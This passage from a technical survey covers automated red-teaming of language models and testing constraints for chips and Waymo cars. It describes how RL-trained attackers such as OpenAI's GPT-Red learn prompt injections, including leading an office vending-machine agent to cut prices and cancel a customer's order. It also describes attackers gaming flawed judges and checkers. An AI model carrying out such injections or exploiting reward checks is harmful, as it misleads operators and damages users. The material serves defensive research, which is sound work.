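| Rewards in the group | Advantage of the best attack | With 0.1 added |
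|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| 0.21, 0.20, 0.20, 0.19 | 1.41 | 0.09 |

In the second group, a difference of 0.01 could easily be scoring noise, but the original formula gives it almost as much weight as a difference of 0.4.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, the attacker learns nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however many of the attempts were wrong. This is a serious problem when the target model is well defended. If each attack has a 1% chance of success and the reward is either 1 or 0, then 89% of groups of 12 will contain no successes.

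Liu and colleagues deal with this by giving partial credit. An attack that gets a hesitant or incomplete answer scores higher than one that gets a clear refusal. If a filter screens incoming messages, an attack that gets past it can earn some reward even when the model refuses. They also start with detailed goals and add vaguer ones as the attacker succeeds more often.

The last part of the method is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which helps to keep the attacks readable and varied. For each word, or piece of a word, that the attacker writes, the penalty is

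β × (q/p − ln(q/p) − 1)

where p is the probability that the trained attacker gave that word, q is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has raised a word's probability from 10% to 40%, the part in brackets is 0.64. If the probability has not changed, it is 0. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.02.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from NVIDIA, shows that this kind of training can make a small model better at attacking. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output that did not contain a readable attack. Training raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training, and from 21% to 29% on six new kinds. Another version of the attacker reached 38% on the new kinds.

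The gain on new goals is smaller but more convincing. The researchers scored the familiar goals with the same kind of model-written checklist that had supplied the reward, so the attacker could have improved there partly by learning to satisfy the checklists. They scored the new goals with separate programs that the attacker had never trained against.

### What happens when the judge is wrong

In an ordinary test campaign, a judge's mistake produces a wrong count. During training, it also changes the attacker, because an attack that the judge wrongly rewards becomes more likely in later rounds. The group formula makes this worse on hard goals. If 11 of 12 attacks fail and the judge wrongly gives the twelfth full marks, that attack has an advantage of 3.3, about twice that of the best attack in the example above.

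In early experiments, NVIDIA researchers wanted to reward attacks that made a model write malware. No simple program can reliably tell malware from harmless code, so their detector checked only whether the reply contained code. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, and when the tested model replied with some code, the detector counted it as a success. The researchers saw little of this after they switched to training on many goals at once, with a five-question checklist for each.

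Exact rules can have gaps too. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had instructions not to output symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program that checked the rule counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI says its attacking models often exploit ambiguous cases like this.

Liu and colleagues found two ways for the bank's attacker to earn rewards without succeeding. In one task, the attacker had to get a particular piece of personal data past a detector. If it left the data out, the detector found nothing, which looked like a success. The program now checks that the data is present before giving any reward.

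The other problem was harder to fix. The judge, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, sometimes gave credit for a reply that broke a different rule from the one being attacked. Liu and colleagues picked out 274 supposed successes in which the judge's explanation looked doubtful. One of them checked each by hand and found that the attack had missed its goal every time. Because they chose suspicious cases, this does not show how often the judge is wrong. They also point out that a judge's error does not prove that the attacker has learned to exploit it.

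A different judge, called Jev, rejected 223 of the 274. But it also rejected about a third of the successes that Opus had credited in a much larger set of replies, and nobody checked how many of those were real. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained on Opus's verdicts agreed with Opus 92% of the time, but it may have learned to copy Opus's mistakes as well.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured judges' errors on a larger scale. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four models and collected 6,642 replies that one automated judge flagged as harmful. Human labellers considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its counts are clear.) The labellers counted a reply as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked, so most of the disagreement was not about technical quality.

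The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies from this collection, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. This overstates the problem for everyday use, because the first judge had already filtered out most of the obvious refusals. Published success rates should still be read with caution, since they are based on the replies that a judge flags.

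The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely a judge is to wrongly count one as a success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, an attack that collects 1,000 harmless replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success. One method in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the text. On one tested model, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that were really harmful. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because sometimes they were all wrong about the same reply. It helped more to collect several flagged replies for each goal before concluding that the model had failed.

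### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is the largest published example of a model trained to attack others. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models. It mainly looks for prompt injections, whether placed in material such as emails and web pages (indirect) or written in the user's own message to try to override the developer's instructions (direct).

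OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks, called defenders, learn at the same time. Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, the files that go with it and a defender.
2. It picks a place for the attack, such as one search result, and a goal, such as making the defender leak a simulated password.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version.
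4. Automated checks give a reward of 0 to any attack that breaks the limits on what a realistic attacker could change.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender's reward depends on the original task because a model that refused to do anything would be very hard to attack, but useless.

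During self-play training, GPT-Red's success rate falls whenever a defender learns to resist a strategy, then recovers when GPT-Red finds another. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker did well mainly against the defender it had trained with. OpenAI also found, in a smaller controlled experiment, that defenders trained through self-play became more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker, and did so faster, even when the fixed attacker could test and revise its attacks.

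Academic groups have also used self-play for red teaming. In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), one evaluator model scores the defender's replies, and those scores help determine the rewards of both the attacker and the defender. An error in the evaluator can therefore distort both rewards at once.

### Revising one attack or making many attempts

OpenAI tested separately whether an attacker does better when it can revise its attacks. The attacker, which was not trained during the experiment, could query a defender a fixed number of times. In one version every query was an independent attempt, while in the other the attacker received the result of each query before writing the next. The researchers measured the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeded.

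Both versions improved with more queries, but revising worked better at every query count, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. Both used the same attacker model, so the advantage came from using feedback within a single campaign. GPT-Red adds training to this. In a later comparison, it succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, and it also tended to use more queries.

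GPT-Red also learned to write programs that send the defender many variations of an attack at once. It tested attacks in simulation before using them on a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### GPT-Red and human testers

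To compare GPT-Red with human testers, OpenAI used a replica of a 2025 indirect prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it wrote one attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the defender first. Part of GPT-Red's lead therefore comes from being able to test attacks, and the rest comes from GPT-Red's training.

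OpenAI cautions that this result does not mean GPT-Red is better than human testers in general, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The competition could not fully measure this ability because it set the scenarios and goals in advance. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content than on text-based prompt injection.

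### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its next production model, with reinforcement learning. It had already used weaker attackers to train earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The table shows how often different sets of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6.

| Attacks | Share that succeeded |
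|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's attacks in the competition scenarios | under 4% |
| Attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| Human attacks from the competition | 0%, after correcting one grading error |

The attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning had succeeded 94.8% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI also found that the training did not harm GPT-5.6's general abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests more often.

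The first row is the most impressive result but the weakest evidence of how GPT-5.6 would do against new attackers, because GPT-Red also supplied the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on. The human attacks are independent of GPT-Red, but people wrote them for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

GPT-5.6 did worse on a harder set of tests. OpenAI had kept the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks out of GPT-5.6's training, along with some datasets and all complex coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the group. OpenAI acknowledges errors in labels or scoring in all of these tests, so some of the remaining failures may not be real.

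None of these results isolates GPT-Red's contribution, since GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways. The controlled comparison of defenders is better evidence that self-play helps, although it used a smaller model and covered only direct injections.

### Auditing agents that follow written instructions

An auditing agent can search for failures without special training. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, starts from seed instructions, which are short descriptions of a situation or behaviour to test. According to Anthropic, an auditor model makes a plan for each seed and then interacts with the tested model over many steps. A judge model scores the whole transcript on several scales, such as deception and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

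The auditor can simulate tools for the tested model to use, and it can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current version, *Inspect Petri*, is a joint project of Meridian Labs and the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute. It includes more than 170 seeds.

Petri's auditor adapts during a conversation, but its weights stay the same. To test for a different behaviour, a researcher needs only a new seed, while a trained attacker may need new training tasks and a new reward. The judge's mistakes can still produce false findings, but they do less damage because the auditor does not learn to cause more of them, as Rosu and Wang's trained auditor did.

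A prompted agent does not get better at attacking from one campaign to the next unless somebody improves its instructions or replaces the underlying model. To measure what training adds, OpenAI gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same ten tasks, which involved making a coding agent leak data. Both could use lessons from earlier attempts, and OpenAI ran each attacker three times. They did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

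## How do constraints describe the conditions a system must handle?

GPT-Red received no reward for an attack that changed something a real attacker could not have changed. To apply that rule, OpenAI had to write down what a real attacker can change. Tests of chips and cars need a similar description. A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which it should work correctly, and constraints describe that set in writing. A generator works only from the constraints, so mistakes in them affect which failures a campaign can find.

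### The envelope as a set

Let X be the set of all tests that a generator could possibly produce. The operating envelope E is the part of X that the designers intend the system to handle. Each constraint accepts or rejects a test, and the tests that pass all n constraints form the set

C = {x ∈ X : c₁(x) and c₂(x) and … and cₙ(x)}

With perfect constraints, C and E would be identical. In practice, C usually omits some conditions that the system should handle, so the campaign never tries them. It also usually includes some that nobody expects the system to handle, so the campaign reports false failures. These reports waste time, but an engineer eventually looks at one and corrects the rule. Omitted conditions are harder to notice because they produce no reports.

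Designers may not fully know E either. Sometimes the system fails under a condition, and they have to decide afterward whether it should have handled that condition.

### Limits, weights and assumptions

A set of constraints for random testing often mixes three kinds of statement:

- **Hard limits** say what can occur. The generator never produces a test that breaks one.
- **Weights** say how often to test each of the things that can occur. The OpenTitan engineers' 98% weight on addresses in or near one range is an example.
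- **Assumptions** say what other people or systems will do, such as the driver of another car, the software running on a processor or the user of a chatbot.

A very low weight works like a limit in a short campaign, because the condition may never come up. Engineers can also make the opposite mistake and turn a common pattern into a limit. The cut-in example in the driving section had lane changes of two to five seconds. If engineers chose that range because most drivers take that long, it should be a weight, since some drivers will swerve across in 1.5 seconds.

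Assumptions differ from limits because the tested system has no control over whether they hold. If A is the assumption and G is the required behaviour, engineers promise only that

A ⇒ G

If the other driver breaks the assumption, nothing the system does counts as violating this promise. An assumption can therefore excuse a real failure, especially if someone adds it afterward.

A test can contain assumptions that nobody wrote down. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision involving a Waymo driverless taxi. The car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view. A simulator that always keeps the officer visible would never test this case, even if its constraints include police officers.

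### Six constraints for a cut-in

The following constraints could describe the envelope for the cut-in, where c is the closing speed, g is the gap when the lane change begins and d is how long the lane change takes.

1. The road is straight and dry, with at least two lanes in the same direction.
2. The tested car drives at 25 m/s.
3. The other car drives at 15 to 25 m/s until it has changed lanes.
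4. It starts to change lanes 5 to 50 metres ahead and takes 2 to 5 seconds.
5. It never brakes harder than 10 m/s², roughly the most that ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road.
6. Its driver leaves enough room, so that g ≥ cd/2 + c²/16.

The first five rules are limits, and the sixth is an assumption about the other driver. The term cd/2 is how much the gap shrinks by halfway through the lane change. The term c²/16 is the distance the tested car then needs in order to match the other car's speed if it brakes at 8 m/s². The rule therefore allows only cut-ins where a car could avoid a crash by braking hard from halfway through the lane change.

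Leaving out the fifth rule would make the constraints too loose. Suppose the other car finishes its lane change 25 metres ahead of the tested car, with both travelling at 25 m/s, and then brakes to a stop. The tested car reacts after half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². If the other car brakes at 10 m/s², the tested car stops about five metres behind it. If the generator sets the other car's braking to 20 m/s², the cars collide, and the campaign reports a failure that could not happen with ordinary tyres.

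The sixth rule could easily be too tight. An engineer might instead require a time to collision of at least four seconds when the lane change begins. No cut-in that meets this simpler rule requires more than 3.3 m/s² of braking from a car that reacts halfway through, so a software fault that prevented the car from braking harder than 4 m/s² would never cause a collision, however many cut-ins the campaign ran.

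The table compares the rules by how hard a car would have to brake if it reacted halfway through the cut-in. The figures are shares of all cut-ins within the ranges above, with every value equally likely.

| Rule about room | Cut-ins allowed | Need 4 to 8 m/s² | Need more than 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| Sixth rule | 85.5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| At least 4 s to collision | 66% | 0% | 0% |

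Without a rule about how much room a cut-in must leave, most of the difficult cut-ins are ones this car could hardly avoid. The four-second rule removes those, but it also removes the 4.5% that would test emergency braking.

Even the sixth rule depends on a judgement about how quickly the tested car should react. It excludes a two-second lane change with a gap of 15 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, because a car that reacts halfway through would need to brake at 10 m/s². A car that brakes at the first sideways movement would need only 3.3 m/s², so this cut-in belongs in the envelope if the designers expect the car to react that early.

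### Chips and the instructions missing from the manual

Chips come closest to having a complete written description of the conditions they must handle. A processor's instruction set defines which instructions are legal and what each one does, and a bus protocol defines which signals may follow which. *ARCUS* (Murali, Saravanan and colleagues), another survey of hardware fuzzers, calls the instruction set "the contract between software and hardware".

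But processors on the market also run instructions that their manuals do not list. A generator that takes its constraints from the manual cannot find these, so tools that search for them start with random bytes and use the processor's error signals to tell which instructions it recognises. Murali and colleagues compare three such tools for x86 processors, the type found in most PCs.

| Tool | Instructions tested | Undocumented instructions found | Found per 1,000 tested |
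|---|---|---|---|
| Sandsifter | 936.6 million | 3.96 million | 4.2 |
| UISFuzz | 131.3 million | 2.16 million | 16.4 |
| SkipScan | 242.1 million | 3.96 million | 16.4 |

An instruction that adds 5 is usually the same as one that adds 6, so UISFuzz saves time by skipping the parts of an instruction that hold a constant or a memory offset. It ran 14% as many tests as Sandsifter, but it missed 1.8 million undocumented instructions, or 46% of Sandsifter's total. According to Murali and colleagues, the skipping was too aggressive. It affected the length of legal instructions and passed over several reserved instructions and several of the bytes that specify an instruction's operands.

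SkipScan doesn't skip those fields blindly, and it uses the rules for prefixes, which are optional bytes at the start of an instruction. It found as many undocumented instructions as Sandsifter with about a quarter of the tests. (The survey's text has SkipScan searching fewer instructions than UISFuzz as well, but its table shows the opposite.)

UISFuzz and SkipScan have the same yield per test, so yield alone would not show that UISFuzz's rules were too tight. Only a comparison with a tool that had looser rules showed this. Sandsifter's total is not a complete list either, and both tools may have missed instructions that nobody has found yet.

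The instruction set also leaves out most of what happens inside the processor, such as how long an instruction takes. Murali and colleagues point out that the behaviour behind many security flaws doesn't violate the specification. Designers made legitimate choices to speed up the processor, and attackers later learned to extract secrets from the timing. To test for this, engineers have to write a new rule about what an observer may learn. The fuzzer Revizor uses such a rule, called a contract, which states what an outsider can observe and when the processor may run instructions ahead of time on a guess. Murali and colleagues warn that such rules can be too broad and raise false alarms, or too narrow and miss real bugs.

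### Roads, weather and traffic

For driving systems, the operating envelope is called the operational design domain. The international standard ISO 34503 sorts the domain's conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). The California DMV, which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, defines the domain as where a system "is designed to properly operate". Its definition lists the area, type of road, speed range, weather, time of day and "other domain constraints".

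Nobody can list everything that a car might meet on a public road. A chip's protocol can forbid any signal it does not define, but an engineer has to decide whether an unlisted road condition, such as a mattress in the lane, is inside the domain the car must handle.

A list of acceptable conditions also doesn't specify which combinations of them are acceptable. Suppose a domain has ten attributes, such as rain, light and traffic density, with four acceptable values each. Taken literally, the list allows about a million combinations, and the designers have probably considered few of them.

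The description may include a map. A Waymo filing shows the company's domain in northern California as a shaded area, which the DMV approved for expansion on 21 November 2025. Software can easily check whether a street is inside that area, but a fixed map doesn't show which lanes a road crew has closed for the night.

### When any text is a valid input

A language model accepts any text, so the words of a test have almost no hard limits. The developer's usage policy forbids some requests, but people can still type them, so they are inside the model's operating envelope, and the correct response is usually to refuse. By contrast, an illegal bus signal may be outside a chip's operating envelope, in which case the designers promise nothing about what the chip will do.

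A description of a model's input has to include who wrote the text and how far the model should trust them. OpenAI uses an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. System and developer instructions take priority over the user's, and text returned by a tool, such as a web page, should not override any of them. Whether a sentence is a legitimate instruction or an attack can therefore depend on its source.

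For attacks, the main part of the description is the threat model, which states what an attacker can change, see and try to achieve. OpenAI set these limits for GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections:

- GPT-Red can change one tool response or a set of unprivileged files. For example, it can replace a single search result or edit a downloaded market report.
- It cannot change privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to a coding agent, or the way a tool works.
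- It can usually see the user's latest message and the original content that it will replace, and it has a limited number of queries to the defender.
- In some tasks, the attack must match the tool's normal output format or stay under a maximum length.

Language models and ordinary programs reject attacks that break these rules. Without these checks, the attacker could learn to succeed by breaking the rules, for instance by rewriting the search tool when a real attacker would control only part of a web page.

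These limits may be too tight because GPT-Red can change only one search result, while a real attacker could own several websites and spread an attack over several results. They may also be too loose about what the attacker sees. After a query, GPT-Red sometimes gets the defender's full record of the task, often with the probability of each piece of text that the defender wrote. Outsiders usually see less. Giving GPT-Red this extra information makes sense for finding weaknesses, but its success rate then does not directly measure what an ordinary attacker could do.

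### Were construction zones outside Waymo's envelope?

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In *Taking riders further safely with freeways* (2025), the company cited "millions of miles logged on freeways" and comprehensive testing. After the launch, its cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones.

Waymo described the early incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. Six times in April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents, updated the software in June and resumed freeway service on 25 June.

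The update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. Waymo said none of these eleven caused a collision or injury. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways from 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. A second recall for closed lanes covered all 4,488 of its cars, and Waymo still had no permanent fix at the end of the month.

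Waymo attributed the failures to "unusual circumstances", according to Claims Journal. *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports a DMV statement to KQED that called them "recurring incursions" and said they had continued after earlier restrictions and fixes. If construction zones were outside the operating envelope, the mistake was letting the cars drive where they might meet one. Otherwise, the cars failed at something they should have been able to do.

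The evidence mostly supports the second interpretation. Waymo's filing describes the recalled systems as capable of driverless freeway operation, and road works are an ordinary part of freeways. The filing treats the incidents as a software defect, and the June update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones and give them higher priority. A 2023 Waymo blog post included a picture of its car's path through a construction zone, but this is weak evidence of what the system was meant to handle on freeways.

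Describing the condition more precisely resolves some of the disagreement. The envelope can exclude driving at speed among road workers in a closed lane, but it must include approaching the closed lane, because the car has to recognise the closure and stay out. In general, a system that has to stay within certain conditions also has to notice when it is about to leave them. Tests of a driving system should therefore include conditions at the edge of its domain and just beyond it.

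It is harder to say whether Waymo tested closed lanes too little. Waymo expands its service in steps that include closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The public documents do not specify how many closures Waymo simulated, how varied they were or what counted as a pass. The October incidents show only that the tests before the June restart did not lead to an adequate fix.

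According to Waymo's filing, some cars entered closed lanes because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Tests could miss this problem because exposing it may require a closure and another hazard at the same time. If each appears independently in one test out of 200, both appear in one out of 40,000. There would then be only a 22% chance that 10,000 tests include the combination at all.

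The June fix may also have been too narrow. It improved how Waymo's cars responded to emergency vehicles when the cars detected that they might be in a construction zone. In November, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Police can slow traffic anywhere on a freeway, so a fix limited to suspected construction zones might not have helped.

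### Narrowing the envelope after a failure

Waymo narrowed its operating envelope by taking its cars off freeways. It had also narrowed it earlier in 2026 because of floods. On faster roads, its cars could slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that might be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As a temporary remedy, Waymo updated its maps and added "weather-related constraints" on when and where the cars could operate, NHTSA noted in its reply.

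Adding a constraint is quicker than fixing the software, but it protects people only if someone can tell when the car is about to break it. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce because the map shows where they are. A rule that banned only closed freeway lanes would depend on the car recognising the closure, which it had failed to do.

Narrowing the envelope also removes test cases. If engineers change the constraints to exclude freeways, the campaign's failure rate may fall even though the software is no better. Two campaigns are therefore comparable only if they use the same envelope, or if the engineers report results for each part of it.

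### Who writes the constraints?

A team that designs both sides of an interface inside a chip can change the specification when it finds a gap, but companies that build self-driving cars can't change the road. More people also have a say in these companies' constraints.

In California, the manufacturer proposes the conditions in which its cars will operate, and the DMV decides whether to approve them. The DMV's deployment rules include a separate application for changing a permit's "operational parameters". As of January 2025, the California Code of Regulations required manufacturers to test under controlled conditions that simulated each intended domain "as closely as practicable" before using public roads. Local emergency officials can now temporarily order driverless cars to stay out of an area, according to Automotive Fleet. The car has to handle these changes while in service, so a test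 generator should vary the restrictions as well as the traffic.

Outside approval is useful because a manufacturer has an incentive to leave difficult conditions out of its tests while still operating in them. Potter reports that for the DMV to lift its freeway ban, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on the road. The DMV has therefore put these hazards inside the envelope, whatever Waymo originally intended.

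Customers may connect a language model to new tools after its developer has written the threat model. A threat model written for web searches may not cover who can edit a shared calendar or a customer database.

### How engineers find gaps

Failures in service reveal gaps, but by then the system is already in use. Engineers also need to test the fix under conditions close to those of the original failure, because it may cover only a narrow version of that failure. In a similar case, Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

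Engineers can look for gaps earlier by running a small part of the campaign with looser constraints. If a failure appears outside the current rules, they decide whether the test was impossible or the rules were wrong. Sandsifter's wide search helped UISFuzz in this way by showing how much the stricter rules had excluded. However, looser constraints also produce more false reports.

They can also compare several descriptions of the same system. Murali and colleagues describe Mishegos, which gives the same bytes to nine disassemblers (programs that translate machine code into readable instructions). If one disagrees with the majority, it is probably wrong. Relying on one description is riskier. IScanU, another instruction scanner, used a single disassembler as its reference, and most of the instructions it flagged as undocumented turned out to be errors in the disassembler. Several disassemblers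 may also agree and still be wrong, because they may share a mistake that came from the same manual.

### Can a model learn the envelope?

A learned model can fill in details that engineers have not written down. For example, a tool called libLISA runs processor instructions, observes their effects and builds a description of what each one does. It then compares these descriptions with Intel's manual, and this comparison has exposed undocumented instructions and differences between processors. Murali and colleagues write that such descriptions could also help build accurate models of x86 processors.

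LibLISA learns what a processor does, but the operating envelope describes what the processor should do. If the processor has a bug, an accurate learned description will include it, and identifying it as a bug requires the manual. A traffic model has the same limitation. It can learn how people drive near road works, but not which road works a company has promised to handle.

Recordings can also miss rare conditions. If a kind of lane closure occurs once per million miles on average, there is a 37% chance that a million miles of recordings contain no example. A model trained on those recordings may treat the closure as impossible.

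Language models can also check constraints that are hard to express as code, such as whether a search result still looks like a search result. OpenAI uses language models for some of GPT-Red's validity checks and judged the checks highly effective, based only on a qualitative assessment.

Learned models are safer for setting weights than for setting hard limits. If a traffic model assigns a lane closure a low probability, the generator can still produce it occasionally, and engineers can set a minimum weight so that it comes up in every campaign. But if engineers turn that estimate into a hard limit, the generator will never produce the closure, and no result from the campaign will show that it is missing.

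## When does guided search find more failures than random sampling?

Once engineers have written the constraints, they can sample tests from them at random or use part of the testing time to guide the search. Guided search finds more failures in the same time when it increases the share of tests that fail by a larger factor than it increases the time per test, and when the campaign runs long enough to make up for the time used for learning. In recent experiments on language models, an evolutionary search usually found 1.5 to 7.5 times as many failures as random sampling in the same time, but guidance made almost no difference on one industrial system.

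### The arithmetic

If a share p of random tests fails, N tests find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

because the campaign finds nothing only if all N tests pass. If one test in 1,000 fails, 1,000 tests have a 63% chance of finding a failure and 3,000 tests have a 95% chance.

Suppose one test in 1,000 fails with random sampling and one in 100 fails with guided search, but each guided test takes three times as much compute as a random one. Guided search also needs a warm-up that takes as much compute as 5,000 random tests and finds no failures. After the warm-up, guided search uses the compute of 300 random tests per failure on average, compared with 1,000 for random sampling.

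| Failures wanted | Cost with random sampling | Cost with guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5,300 |
| 7 | 7,000 | 7,100 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 7,400 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 35,000 |

Guided search becomes cheaper from the eighth failure on. In general, it is cheaper for finding k failures when

k > W / (1/p − c/q)

where W is the cost of the warm-up, c is the cost of a guided test and q is the share of guided tests that fail. If c is at least q/p, guided search never catches up. Here q/p is 10, so guided tests could cost almost ten times as much as random ones and still win in a long enough campaign.

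Guidance helps little when failures are common. If one random test in 20 fails, even a search whose every test fails would have to find 295 failures to make up for the same warm-up. The warm-up matters less when failures are rare. If one random test in 100,000 fails and guidance again makes failures ten times as common, guided search needs fewer tests on average, including the warm-up, even to find one failure. But 5,000 warm-up tests would have only a 5% chance of including a failure, so the search would have to learn from near misses.

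The calculation counts every failure separately, even if several have the same cause.

### How much overhead can a systematic method afford?

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, compared random testing with an ideal method. They divide a program's possible inputs into k groups, so that either every input in a group exposes the same error or none does. The ideal method tries one input from each group, in random order. Each of its tests takes c times as long as a random test, because the method has to analyse the program to find the groups. Random testing skips the analysis but often picks inputs from groups it has already tried.

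Suppose there are 100 equally large groups and c is 2. By the time random testing has run 80 tests, it has reached groups containing 55% of all inputs, while the ideal method has reached 40%. Both have reached 80% by the time random testing has run 160 tests. After that the ideal method is ahead, because random tests increasingly fall in groups that have already been tested.

If the goal is to reach groups containing a share x of all inputs, the ideal method can be faster only if

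c < 1 / (e × x × (1 − x))

where e is about 2.718 and x is at least 63%. For 90% of inputs the limit is 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the ideal method must therefore take less than 41 milliseconds per test, or random testing will get there first on average.

The limit on c comes from the largest number of tests that random testing can need. After n random tests, a group containing a share p of the inputs is still untried with probability about e^(−np), so it adds p × e^(−np) to the untried share on average. This is at most 1/(en) for any p, so the k groups together leave at most k/(en) untried, and random testing needs at most k/(e(1 − x)) tests. The ideal method needs xk tests, and the limit on c is the ratio of these two numbers.

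If the goal is instead to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time, the limit depends on how rare the errors are. With 1,000 groups and errors that each affect one input in a billion, the ideal method could spend about a million times as long as random testing on each test and still find as many errors.

In practice, the groups aren't known in advance, so a systematic method must keep its overhead below these limits to be more efficient than random testing. Böhme and Paul also recount older experiments in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*. Duran and Ntafos found that random testing exposed about as many errors as methods that divide the inputs into groups and test each group. Hamlet and Taylor repeated the experiments with other settings, and the systematic methods always did better, but not by much.

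Böhme and Paul also suggest starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones when reaching a new group at random is expected to take longer than one systematic test. With equally large groups and c = 2, testing should switch after reaching half of them. In simulations, this combination did at least about as well as the better of the two methods. The hardware fuzzer SymbFuzz similarly calls a solver when coverage stops growing.

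### Three ways to choose from the same features

Researchers from BMW and the Technical University of Munich made the closest direct comparison of random, combinatorial and evolutionary test generation. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, January 2026) introduced an evolutionary tool for testing applications built on language models. The tool found 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods on average, and up to 4.3 times as many. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, September 2026) extended the comparison to five systems, 18 combinations of system and language model, and over a million tests.

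One of the five systems is a plain language model that receives harmful requests. Two are in-car assistants that recommend places to visit, and two control functions such as windows, lights and heating. Each pair has one open-source assistant and one industrial assistant from BMW.

A test starts as a list of features. For navigation, these include the type of place, its price and rating, and the politeness of the request. Other features drop words, add fillers such as "hm", or replace words with similar-sounding ones, to imitate speech and speech recognition errors. Constraints remove combinations that make no sense, such as a type of food for a car repair shop. A language model then turns the features into a short request. There are 11.7 million combinations of features for navigation and 1.87 billion for car control. The safety tests had no constraints between features because the researchers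 saw no clear conflicts.

The methods differ in how they choose the features:

- **Random sampling** draws each value at random. With the constraints, this is constrained random testing without any weights from engineers.
- **Combinatorial testing** chooses tests so that every combination of values for any four features appears at least once.
- **ASTRAL**, an earlier tool for safety tests, tries to cover every combination of its features. The researchers ran it with its own smaller set of features.
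- **STELLAR** keeps a population of 20 tests and recombines and alters those with the worst-scoring replies.

Testing every combination of feature values soon becomes impractical. Eight features with five values each have 390,625 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to test at five seconds each. Covering every combination of values for any four features takes far fewer tests, because each test covers 70 of these smaller combinations at once. This requires at least 625 tests, which would take less than an hour, although a real set would be somewhat larger.

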